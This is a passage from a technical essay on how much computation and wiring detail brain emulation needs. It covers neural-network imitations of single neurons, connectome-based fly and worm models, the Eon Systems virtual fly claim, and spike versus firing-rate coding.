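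The researchers first tested the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough. For the pyramidal cell, many of the designs they tried failed. The one that worked had seven layers of 128 channels, which their own institute, ELSC, equates to about 600 to 900 artificial point neurons in *In the Spotlight*. On new input, this network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage.

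The network scored 0.9911 for spikes on AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher chance of a spike to a randomly chosen millisecond that contains one than to a randomly chosen millisecond that doesn't. A perfect predictor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Small shortfalls matter because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once a second, a predictor that wrongly flags 1% of the silent milliseconds produces about ten false spikes for every real one.

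The simulated cell was hard to imitate mainly because of its NMDA receptors, which let current through only when neurotransmitter arrives and the local voltage is already high. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on the activity of nearby synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the cell.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network needs from its design. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps into 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond. The other six layers take 3.4 million. The total is about 1e10 steps per second, or 2e10 FLOP/s if each multiplication and each addition counts separately. That is at least 10,000 times what a Hodgkin-Huxley unit needs. However, more than half of the computation is spent combining the synaptic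 inputs, a step that the figures for the simpler models leave out.

### Smaller networks for the same neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues themselves described their network as an upper limit on the neuron's complexity, since a much smaller one might do the same job. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found one using the same data. Their unit, the ELM neuron, has about 20 internal variables, each of which decays at its own rate:

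m(t) = κ m(t−1) + λ(1 − κ)Δm(t)

Here m is one of the internal variables, κ is the fraction of it that is kept from one time step to the next, and λ scales the updates. A small neural network computes the change Δm from the synaptic inputs and the current values of all the internal variables. A weighted sum of these variables gives the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike.

The original network had about 10 million trainable parameters, and the ELM neuron matched its accuracy with 53,000. A version that first adds up the inputs on each of 45 simulated branches reached an AUC above 0.9915 with 5,329 parameters, but only when the branches grouped inputs that were neighbours on the real dendrites. This supports Amodei's suggestion that simple sums within each branch are enough. However, the unit isn't a pure tree, because every branch feeds into every hidden unit of the small network.

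Spieler and colleagues didn't state the required computing power in FLOP/s. But if each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, 5,329 parameters require about 1e7 FLOP/s. The same rule gives 2e10 for the original network, which agrees with Carlsmith's figure. The estimated computing power needed to imitate this neuron fell about two-thousandfold in three years. Since the neuron hadn't changed, the original figure shouldn't be treated as a fact about neurons. Carlsmith draws a comparison with a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do everything a supercomputer can.

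A unit can also be too simple. On the same data, a leaky integrate-and-fire model reached an AUC of only 0.91, and letting its threshold adapt didn't help. This may partly be a training problem, because the researchers suspect that the fitted models never reached their spiking threshold. Still, an ELM neuron with one internal variable and no hidden layer reached only 0.93. Good predictions required 10 to 20 internal variables, compared with one or two in the simple spiking models.

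Human neurons may be harder to imitate than the rat cell in these experiments. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, the dendrites of a human pyramidal neuron in the cortex's upper layers total about 11.6 millimetres in length, compared with 5.5 in rodents. Shapira and colleagues report that a simulated human neuron can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. Artificial networks also imitated the human neuron less accurately than the rat neuron at every network depth tested. No one has published an ELM fit for the human neuron like the 2023 fit for the rat cell, so it is not yet settled how much more computing power the human neuron would need.

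All of these networks imitate a simulated neuron, and the simulation may be wrong. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) compares the networks' error with the simulation's error for three classes of human inhibitory neuron. Its networks ran up to 3,640 times faster than the detailed models, and differed from them less than the models differed from recordings of real cells. For these cells, imitating the detailed models more closely would do little to make the predictions match real cells better. The range of inputs also matters. An earlier system, *NOBLE* (2025), used only square pulses of current, a standard laboratory test that looks nothing like the input a neuron receives in a working brain.

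### Whether every neuron needs its own unit

Some of the detail in these models may be unnecessary because the brain doesn't depend on what any single neuron does. Neurons are noisy, and many may carry overlapping information. If 100 neurons carry the same signal with independent noise, their average has a tenth of the noise of a single neuron, and one reliable unit could replace them all. Activity may also be low-dimensional, meaning that a few signals account for most of it. If the firing rates of 1,000 neurons are all weighted sums of ten signals, a program could compute the ten signals directly and leave out the neurons.

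Population models take this approach. A well-known one, which Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan introduced in 1972, tracks the average activity E of a group of excitatory neurons and the average activity I of a group of inhibitory ones. In a simplified form, the excitatory group follows

τ dE/dt = −E + S(w₁E − w₂I + P)

where P is input from elsewhere, w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the connections, and S is an S-shaped function that keeps activity within limits. The inhibitory group has a matching equation. If one such pair stood for 1,000 neurons and took 30 operations per millisecond, it would cost 30 FLOP/s per neuron, less than a third of Carlsmith's budget for a ReLU.

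A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives is some evidence for this. It produces rhythms that control muscles, and simulations with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythm. Carlsmith suggests that a program might generate the rhythm directly, without any neuron models. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, pointed out that its biological details also help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most models can't reproduce. A model that reproduces the rhythm could therefore fail when conditions change.

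Averaging also fails when individual neurons do different jobs. Researchers think the dendrites and cell body of one locust neuron carry out the logarithms, multiplication and addition that help the insect avoid collisions. A program could do that arithmetic without simulating the ion channels, but it couldn't replace the neuron with the average of its neighbours. Low-dimensional recordings are weak evidence for averaging if they come from an animal repeating one simple task, because the task may need only a few signals.

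Artificial networks allow a more direct test of how to divide resources between the number of units and their complexity. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) trained networks of ELM neurons to add spoken digits or predict Wikipedia text. With a fixed number of parameters, the networks did best with a moderate number of moderately complex units, and did much worse when the units were very few or very simple. When the researchers quadrupled the parameter budget for the text task, the best design went from 512 units with 15 internal variables each to 1,024 units with 25 each.

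They explain this by both noise and redundancy. A more complex unit represents its signal more accurately, up to a limit, while each added unit duplicates more of what the others represent. Redundancy is a reason to stop adding units, but it doesn't justify reducing a network to a handful of averages. These were artificial networks, so the best balance for them is weak evidence of how many neurons a brain could do without.

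Complex units can partly make up for other missing features. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) gave each unit inputs from either one relevant region of the sensory data, such as neighbouring sound frequencies, or a random selection. Using inputs from one region improved accuracy, but less so as the units became more complex. On spoken digits, the advantage disappeared for the most complex units. A brain-like connectome may therefore matter less when the units are more neuron-like.

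Branches can also substitute for whole neurons. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* describes a fair way to compare the two. A layer of eight point neurons with eight inputs has 64 connections. A layer of four neurons with four inputs and four branches each also has 64, but sends out only half as many signals. An engineer can make this exchange, but someone who requires one unit for every biological neuron can't reduce the number of neurons, so the branches only add computation.

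### Two precise versions of "neuron-like"

The requirement can specify which variables a unit has, or how well the unit predicts a real neuron.

A unit is neuron-like in form if it stands for one neuron, has a membrane potential that carries over from moment to moment and leaks towards rest, and sends an all-or-nothing pulse when that potential reaches a threshold. A stricter definition could also require ion channels or separate voltages for the dendrites.

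Judged by fit, a unit is neuron-like if it can predict a real neuron's spikes to within 2 milliseconds on synaptic input not used to fit it. Its predictions must be at least 90% as accurate as those given by the neuron's own response to a repeat of that input. Both the 2-millisecond window and the 90% threshold are choices, and a much wider window would do if only firing rates matter.

| Unit | FLOP/s per neuron | By form | By fit |
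|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100 | Fails: no voltage or spikes | Fails: 10 ms steps are too coarse |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | about 5,000 | Passes | Not shown; did badly on the simulated rat cell |
| Izhikevich | about 10,000 | Passes | Not shown |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | about 1,000,000 | Passes | Not shown |
| Detailed multi-compartment | perhaps 1e13 | Passes, including the stricter version | Not shown |
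| Seven-layer network | 1e10 to 2e10 | Fails: no voltage that carries over | Not shown; did well on the simulated rat cell |
| ELM neuron with branches | about 1e7 | Fails: no internal variable has to be the voltage | Not shown; did well on the simulated rat cell |

The version by form is easy to check, and a unit that needs about 5,000 FLOP/s satisfies it. But a model that predicted the simulated rat cell poorly passes this version, and two that predicted the cell well fail. The version by fit is closer to what most people want from a neuron model, but no model in the table has passed it for a cortical neuron, because experimenters can't yet control or record all of a neuron's synaptic inputs.

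Models of retinal ganglion cells can take light as their input instead of synaptic signals. In one study that Carlsmith lists, a simple model's spike trains matched the real ones about as closely as the real ones matched each other on repeated trials. The model nearly passes, but it reproduces all the processing between the light and the ganglion cell's spikes, including that of the cells in between. The result shows that this part of the retina is predictable under the conditions tested, but it doesn't establish how complex a model of each neuron would need to be.

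## A brain-like connectome

Even a perfect model of a neuron will give the wrong output if its inputs come from the wrong neurons. Researchers have tested, mostly in flies and worms, how closely a model's wiring has to match a brain's.

### Four strengths of the requirement

A modeller can write a connectome as a square table W with one row and one column for each neuron. The entry w_ij is the effect that a spike from neuron j has on neuron i. It is positive if the connection is excitatory, negative if it is inhibitory, and zero if there is no connection. Requirements for the wiring differ in how much of this table they specify.

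A *statistical match* requires only that W have the right overall properties, such as its size, the share of nonzero entries, and how much the number of connections varies between neurons. A network with as many neurons and connections as the cortex, like the one planned for JUPITER, would meet a weak version of this requirement.

A *cell-type match* requires the model to have the same connection rate as the brain between each pair of cell types. If 10% of the possible connections from one type to another exist in the brain, then 10% must exist in the model, but the program may choose them at random.

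A *neuron-level match* requires the right entries to be non-zero, so that each unit has the same partners as the neuron it stands for. A *weighted match* also requires the right sign and strength for every connection.

These requirements differ enormously in how much information they need. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models 45,669 neurons of 64 types. Those neurons could form about 2.1 billion connections, of which the model includes 1.5 million. A statistical match specifies only a few numbers, and a cell-type match at most 4,096 (64 × 64). A neuron-level match must correctly specify whether each of the 2.1 billion possible connections exists, and a weighted match must also specify the sign and strength of the 1.5 million that do.

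### What electron microscopy reveals

Researchers map connectomes mainly with electron microscopy. They preserve a dead animal's brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice. Software traces the neurons from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The map shows the shape of each cell and the position of each synapse, which is enough for a neuron-level match. A small block of tissue can be enough for a statistical or cell-type match if it is typical of the rest.

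A weighted match needs information that electron microscopy images mostly lack. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, the images capture little about which neurotransmitter a neuron releases, which receptors a synapse has, or where the ion channels are. Researchers therefore have to estimate these properties. For FlyWire, the map of an adult fruit fly's brain described in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, they used software to predict the synapses and their neurotransmitters from the images. Modellers then infer a connection's sign from the neurotransmitter and its strength from the number of synapses between the neurons.

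Complete synapse-level maps exist for very few species, so *Rethinking scale in network neuroscience* (2025) concentrates on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly. It describes the maps of mouse and human cortex as partial. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by September 2025 researchers had also imaged several whole larval zebrafish brains and were correcting the traced neurons. They estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping a human brain's neurons would cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

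A partial map of a brain's wiring can still help researchers design a model. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises work based on MICrONS, a map of part of the mouse's visual cortex. In that work, artificial networks whose initial weights and spatial layout reflected the measured wiring outperformed unconstrained networks on decision-making tasks.

### A whole fly brain with one free parameter

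Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used FlyWire to build an approximate weighted match. Their model has 127,400 neurons, all identical leaky integrate-and-fire units. A simple rule gives the connection from neuron j to neuron i:

w_ij = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts

The number of synapses comes from the map. The sign comes from the predicted neurotransmitter and is negative if neuron j mainly releases GABA or glutamate. Most other values, such as the firing threshold, come from earlier research on flies. Shiu and colleagues fitted only the 0.275, choosing it so that driving the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. With the model's time constants, about 160 excitatory synapses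 must receive a spike at the same moment to bring a resting unit to its threshold.

Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct. They tested many of these predictions by using light to activate 106 cell types in living flies, one type at a time, and watching whether the feeding tube extended. The model predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was 95% accurate on this test, but always predicting no extension would have been 87% accurate. On the remaining predictions, the model was 84% accurate.

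They also shuffled the connection weights at random, keeping their overall distribution the same. The sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled wiring. A statistical match is therefore not enough to reproduce this reflex. The experiment doesn't rule out that a cell-type match would be enough, because shuffling all the weights also destroys the connection rates between types. The comparison is also biased towards the real wiring, because Shiu and colleagues had tuned the free parameter on that wiring with the same sugar input.

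The signs of the connections seem to matter more than their exact strengths. When Shiu and colleagues raised or lowered the free parameter by 30% and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy was still 88% or 85%. That test scales every connection together, so it doesn't show how much error in individual strengths the model could tolerate. Treating glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory reversed the sign for about a quarter of neurons. False positives in the screen then rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter-sensing neurons no longer suppressed MN9.

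Some of the model's wrong predictions have a clear cause. Every unit stays silent until something excites it, so an inhibitory neuron has no effect on its neighbours unless they are already active. The model also omits gap junctions, where neurons pass current directly to one another, because researchers cannot identify them in the fly images. It leaves out chemical signals that spread outside the wiring as well.

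### Wiring combined with a task

Lappalainen and colleagues also started from fly wiring, but they used training to find the properties the map lacked. They combined partial maps of the visual system and repeated the resulting pattern across 721 columns, since the fly's eye has a regular structure. In their model, the number of synapses between two neurons depends only on the neurons' types and relative positions. The model is therefore more detailed than a cell-type match, but it doesn't copy any individual fly's wiring.

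The synapse counts came from the maps, and the signs came from data on neurotransmitters and receptors. That left 734 unknown parameters, namely a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Lappalainen and colleagues fitted these by training the network to estimate motion in videos, without using recordings of neural activity. They repeated the training to obtain 50 models and compared the models' activity with results from 26 earlier studies.

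Some cells in the fly's visual system respond more strongly when the light gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. Together, the models correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types where it was known. They also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond to motion in particular directions.

Lappalainen and colleagues then removed information to see which predictions got worse:

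- With the full wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the models still predicted brightness preferences well but predicted direction selectivity poorly.
- With only the connections between cell types, the trained models predicted neural activity poorly.
- With the connections between individual neurons but no synapse counts, the trained models could predict which cells were direction-selective, but not which direction they preferred.
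- Predicting brightness preferences accurately required the signs.

A cell-type match was therefore not enough for this circuit. Detecting motion means comparing neighbouring points in an image, so it matters which individual neurons connect. A brain region with less spatial order might depend less on the exact wiring between neurons.

These experiments withheld information about the wiring but did not scramble the wiring itself. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) compared the real wiring with random wiring on a simpler task, recognising the direction of a moving edge. After five training steps, the error was 0.51 with the real wiring and 0.70 with the random wiring, but both networks had started from parameters learned on the real wiring. When Dhiman gave both the same random start, the difference in error almost vanished. The real network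 was also less active than the random one, but no less active than a rewired network that kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections.

Dhiman's experiment is a good reason to distrust comparisons in which someone has tuned the parameters on the real wiring, including Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the wiring itself doesn't matter. Dhiman trained the networks for at most ten steps, and all the errors after a random start were close to 0.5. If he averaged the error over the two coordinates of the answer, as is common, a network could get that score by always answering zero. His rewiring also swapped only 250,000 pairs of connections in a network with 1.5 million connections, so at least two-thirds of the original connections remained. And he measured how fast the networks learned, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues measured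 how well their simulated neurons' activity matched a real fly's.

### The same wiring with different activity

Even an exact weighted match can leave a network's activity undetermined. Suppose neurons A and B inhibit each other with strength 1, and each receives a constant input of 1. Their firing rates settle where

r_A = max(0, g(1 − r_B)) and r_B = max(0, g(1 − r_A))

The gain g is how strongly a neuron responds to its total input. With the same table W, both neurons settle at a rate of 1/3 if g is 0.5. If g is 2, any small difference between them grows until one fires at a rate of 2 and the other is silent.

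Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in larger networks. A "teacher" network stands in for the brain. They trained a "student" network with the same wiring but different gains and biases (a bias is a constant added to a neuron's input) to reproduce the teacher's activity. Beiran reports in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* that the connectome often did not determine the activity of a network that performs a specific task. Fitting the student to recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity.

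Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 models had a similar ambiguity. All had the same wiring and had trained on the same task, but they differed in how cells of type T4c responded to motion. In real flies, these cells respond to upward motion. One group of models reproduced this, but in another group the cells responded to downward motion, and in a third they had no preferred direction. The groups' average errors on the task were nearly equal, at 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The models with correct T4c responses also had the right responses in two of the cell types that provide input to T4c. This supports Beiran's finding that a few recordings can resolve much of the ambiguity.

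Wiring also predicts a network's activity better when it is sparse. In a separate simulation, Lappalainen and colleagues built networks that recognised handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its wiring and task alone. The median correlation between reconstructed and true activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every level of sparsity.

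This is encouraging for brain simulations because brains are very sparsely wired. The fly model has only 0.07% of the possible connections. But signals in the digit networks flowed in only one direction. Brains and Beiran's networks have loops, which can amplify small differences between neurons, as they did with A and B.

### Four decades of the worm's connectome

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. If a connectome were enough to simulate an animal, this worm should have been the first success. It has not been simulated successfully, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk by a researcher who is trying to do it.

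A team at Hiroshima University released a model of the worm's movement circuits in 2004. It responded to virtual pokes on the head but did little else. Because nobody had measured the neurons' electrical properties, the team used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began work in 2011, lacked the same data. David Dalrymple, who started a parallel project at MIT, wrote in 2011 that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012.

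The problem was still open in 2025, at least by the essay's standard that a simulated worm should keep responding to new disturbances as a real one would. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that more limited models based on the worm's wiring, some with simulated bodies, now reproduce specific behaviours.

The early projects lacked tools as well as data. Electrodes could measure the electrical properties of only about three neurons at a time, and microscopes fast enough to follow activity throughout a worm's brain came later. A colour-coded map of the worm's cell types, published in 2021, let researchers identify individual neurons in whole-brain recordings. At first, researchers found no correlation between these recordings and the connectome, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Two later preprints from Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton have begun to reconcile the recordings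 with the connectome.

The history of projects to simulate the worm is strong evidence that a connectome alone isn't enough to simulate an animal. It doesn't show that the connectome is unnecessary, because none of these projects had the other measurements a simulation would need.

### Different wiring with the same activity

Brains can also produce the same pattern of activity with different sets of connection strengths, which biologists call *degeneracy*. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder found an example when they simulated the rhythm of the crab's stomach circuit.

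*Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes a similar result for a model of the dentate gyrus, a brain region involved in memory. The synaptic weights in its 47 successful networks spanned much of the range the researchers searched. Four of the networks behaved almost identically despite very different weights, and some networks effectively lacked certain connections. In one, a whole class of cells never fired because its input was too weak.

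A strict weighted match would reject most of these networks even though they all work. Despite this degeneracy, a modeller couldn't change the weights freely. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* explains that many biological models are "sloppy", meaning that their behaviour is sensitive to only a few combinations of parameters. Suppose behaviour depends on a connection's strength multiplied by the gain of the neuron that receives it. A brain with strength 2 and gain 0.5 behaves like one with strength 0.5 and gain 2, since the product is 1 in both. A model that takes the strength from one brain and the gain from the other has a product of 4 or 0.25, and may not work. A useful tolerance would therefore limit errors in the combinations that matter, rather than let each weight vary independently.

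### The claim of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and ate. The company said it had connected an emulation of a complete fly brain to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, says Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly.

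Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims. The team mainly combined published parts. The brain is based on a model by Shiu and colleagues, and Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. Lappalainen and colleagues' model supplies the visual activity, but the team calls this "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on the fly's behaviour. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

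The simulated brain controls the fly's legs only indirectly. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's team selected a few of them and set by hand how their activity would affect steering, forward speed, grooming and feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turned the commands into movements. The team acknowledges that its results don't prove structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

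Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with a simulation she and her colleagues call a "digital sphinx". *The digital sphinx* connects a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body through an artificial network, and trains that network with reinforcement learning until the fly walks. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the fly vision model, says that a random network connected in this way might also make the fly walk. He adds that Eon hasn't published enough detail to show whether its model is more accurate than a random network. Shiu partly agrees, saying that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

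The sphinx shows that realistic walking is not evidence of a correct connectome. It is less clear how far this applies to Eon's fly, because accounts differ on how its brain and body were joined. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join them, while Eon describes imitation learning for the body's controllers and a hand-chosen link to the brain. A trained link can compensate for the wrong brain, as the sphinx's does, but a hand-chosen one is less able to.

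Eon could test this by shuffling the connectome and changing nothing else. Judging by Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test, the virtual fly would probably stop feeding, because signals from the sugar-sensing neurons would rarely reach MN9. It might still walk, since the controllers can produce the leg movements without a correctly wired brain. In that case, the video would be some evidence for the wiring of the feeding circuit but almost none for the wiring of the rest of the brain.

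### Human brains and how close is close enough

Nobody can yet check whether a model is a neuron-level or weighted match for a human brain, because no complete map of one exists. A complete map would still lack most of the molecular information needed to work out connection strengths. Researchers would also want recordings of the same brain's activity, but such paired data are very rare even for animals. Optical recording of individual neurons reaches only about three-quarters of a millimetre into tissue, according to the *Asterisk* essay, so it can't cover a whole human brain.

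Even with a perfect map, someone would have to decide how much error to allow. Human brains differ from one another, and a model of a generic human brain shouldn't have to resemble one person's brain more closely than other people's brains do. If d measures the difference between two connectomes, a natural tolerance is

d(model, brain A) ≤ typical d(brain A, brain B)

where A and B are the brains of two healthy people.

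The choice of d depends on the animal. In the worm, researchers can find the same neuron in different individuals and compare its connections, but White's map combined data from five worms, so a model that matched it perfectly might not match any one of them. Two human brains probably have different numbers of neurons, in which case their neurons can't all be paired one to one. For a generic human brain, d would have to compare connection rates between cell types, perhaps accounting for the cells' positions. A cell-type match with spatial rules, like the one in the fly vision model, is therefore about as strict as this requirement can reasonably be.

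Copying a particular person's brain requires a stricter tolerance, because the copy has to be closer to that person's brain than to anyone else's. The natural limit would be how much the person's own wiring changes from day to day. Electron microscopy can't measure this change because it destroys the brain it maps.

None of these requirements by itself changes the amount of arithmetic, because the number of synaptic events depends on the number of synapses and how often spikes reach them, however the connections are arranged. A stricter requirement can raise the FLOP/s indirectly by preventing an engineer from removing connections that performance doesn't depend on. A program can save some of that arithmetic by replacing several synapses between the same two point neurons with a single weight, as both fly models do, because a point neuron adds up all its inputs in one place. A model with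 separate dendritic branches may have to keep those synapses separate.

The memory needed, however, depends heavily on the requirement. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so an uncompressed list of the targets of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses takes about 460 to 4,600 terabytes.

| Requirement | What a program must store for a human brain | Can researchers check it today? |
|---|---|---|
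| Statistical match | A few numbers | Roughly, from samples of tissue |
| Cell-type match | One rate for each pair of types (9 million if there are 3,000 types) | Only in the parts of the cortex that researchers have mapped |
| Neuron-level match | About 460 to 4,600 terabytes of connections | No |
| Weighted match | The connections plus their weights, which Izhikevich put at 10,000 terabytes | No |

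Izhikevich avoided storing the connections by regenerating the anatomy at every step. This works only for wiring that a program can produce from a rule, such as wiring that matches a brain statistically or by cell type. No known rule would regenerate the connections of a particular person's brain, so a program that had to match them would need to store every one in memory.

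## Spikes, firing rates and time steps

A connectome gives the routes of signals but not their form. Two models could share the same table of connections W while one passes on every spike and the other average firing rates. Carlsmith's list of features includes both binary spikes and brain-like average firing rates, and a model can have either without the other.

### Passing on spikes or averages

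In a spiking network, neuron j sends s_j = 1 in any time step when it fires and 0 in every other step. Each receiving neuron i adds up

Σ_j w_ij s_j

and the total raises or lowers its voltage. Since s_j is always 0 or 1, the program doesn't have to multiply anything. It adds the weight w_ij when a spike arrives and otherwise does nothing.

A rate-based network replaces the individual spikes with r_j, the number of spikes per second averaged over some period. The receiving unit works out its own rate as

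r_i = f(Σ_j w_ij r_j)

where f is a non-linear function such as the ReLU.

Averaging spikes into a firing rate can change what the receiving neuron does. For example, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron might have a time constant of 20 milliseconds, fire once its voltage is 15 millivolts above rest, and gain 6 millivolts from each incoming spike. If three spikes arrive 2 milliseconds apart, the voltage climbs about 16 millivolts and the neuron fires. If they arrive 40 milliseconds apart, the voltage never gets more than 7 millivolts above rest and the neuron doesn't fire. The sender produced three spikes in 100 milliseconds both times, or 30 a second, so a rate-based unit would respond identically.

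Some animals depend on precise spike timing. Carlsmith cites work on sensory systems that use spikes timed to a millisecond or less, including those that encode visual patterns in salamanders and the direction of sounds in barn owls. An owl locates a sound partly by comparing when it arrives at each ear. If the ears are 5 centimetres apart, a sound from directly to one side reaches the far ear about 150 microseconds after the near one. For a sound four degrees from straight ahead, the delay is only about 10 microseconds. To tell this sound from one straight ahead, the owl needs neurons that preserve that delay, which would be lost by averaging over even one millisecond. Neurons further along can then represent the direction by their firing rates, so one animal can use both timing and rate codes.

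A simulation with 1-millisecond steps would put the spikes from both ears in the same step. Steps of 10 microseconds would separate them but require a hundred times as many updates. The program could instead store the exact time of each spike, which takes much less computing power if spikes are rare.

Neuroscientists have also obtained many results using firing rates alone. One brain implant that Carlsmith cites used spike counts in 100-millisecond windows for one user and 20-millisecond windows for another. This shows that a device can extract useful information from rates, but the brain itself may still use the timing of spikes.

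A common argument for firing rates is that a neuron's responses to a repeated stimulus vary, and if the spike timings vary more than the counts, the counts seem more dependable. The neuroscientist Romain Brette replied in 2015 that variable timings need not be random, because they may reflect changes in the state of the neuron or its neighbours between trials.

Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed one spike among millions in a simulated brain, and within half a second the whole network's firing pattern was different. Real brains keep working despite constant random disturbances of this size, so they presumably don't rely on a precise network-wide pattern of spikes. That argument is much weaker for the owl's hearing, because each new sound resets the timing of the neurons that respond to it.

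Firing rates take time to measure. A neuron that averages one spike a second will probably produce none in a given 100 milliseconds, and so will a neuron that averages two. Over the same interval, a group of 1,000 such neurons would produce about 100 spikes in the first case and 200 in the second, which is an easy difference to detect. So if the brain uses rates to make fast decisions, it has to pool many neurons or rely on cells that briefly fire much faster than average.

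Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all. A requirement for "spikes" is therefore too vague, because it doesn't specify how precisely the model must time them. A modeller could measure the necessary precision by shifting every spike in a working model by a random amount and increasing the shifts until performance drops. The limit might be microseconds for an owl's hearing and tens of milliseconds for a circuit that holds a posture.

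### Neurons that signal without spikes

An accurate model of real neurons can fail the binary-spike requirement. The human retina has about 100 million photoreceptors, none of which spike. As Carlsmith notes, they release more or less neurotransmitter as their voltage changes, and so do the bipolar cells that receive their signals. Biologists call this graded signalling. Ganglion cells then send spikes to the rest of the brain through roughly a million axons.

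Graded signalling is also common in invertebrates. Many *C. elegans* neurons rely mainly on it, so a model in which all 302 of the worm's neurons sent binary spikes would pass the test by misrepresenting how they signal.

The obvious fix is to require each unit to signal in the same way as the neuron it stands for. This hardly changes the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. A graded synapse has no separate events, so a program has to update it at regular intervals. But if each photoreceptor had ten synapses, updating them all every millisecond would take only 1e12 operations a second, a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain's synaptic events.

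Even neurons that spike may not send purely binary signals. Carlsmith mentions recent evidence that processes inside a neuron other than firing can affect what happens at its synapses. Researchers don't yet know how much this matters for performing tasks.

### Ordinary networks that signal with spikes

Networks that nobody designed to resemble a brain can also meet the binary-spike requirement. Engineers can train an ordinary artificial network, keep its weights, and replace each unit with one that spikes. They do this mainly to save energy, and it avoids the difficulty of training a spiking network directly. As *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains, the aim is for each spiking unit's firing rate to match the output of the unit it replaces.

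Chen, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *One-Timestep is Enough*, give the equations for the usual replacement, an integrate-and-fire unit without a leak. At each step the unit adds its input x to its stored voltage v. If the total reaches a threshold θ, the unit spikes and subtracts θ, keeping whatever is left over:

v(t) = v(t−1) + x(t) − θ s(t)

where s(t) is 1 if the unit spikes and 0 if it doesn't.

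Suppose the original unit's output was 0.3 and θ is 1. The new unit receives 0.3 at every step, so its voltage goes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. It spikes at the fourth step and keeps 0.2. It spikes again at the seventh and tenth steps, for a rate of three spikes in ten steps, or 0.3 per step. A negative input never brings the voltage to the threshold, so the unit doesn't spike, just as a ReLU outputs zero.

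If the network stops after four steps, the unit has spiked once and its rate is 0.25 instead of 0.3. The error is the leftover voltage divided by the number of steps, 0.2/4 = 0.05. Running more steps reduces this error but delays the network's answer. Errors also arise when the original output exceeds the threshold, because the unit can spike only once per step. Spikes that reach the next layer unevenly cause errors too.

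Language models and many recent image-recognition networks are transformers, which are harder to convert to spiking form. According to *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of training methods for spiking networks, several transformer operations have no natural spiking equivalent, including attention, which multiplies signals together. Researchers have still built spiking approximations of these operations.

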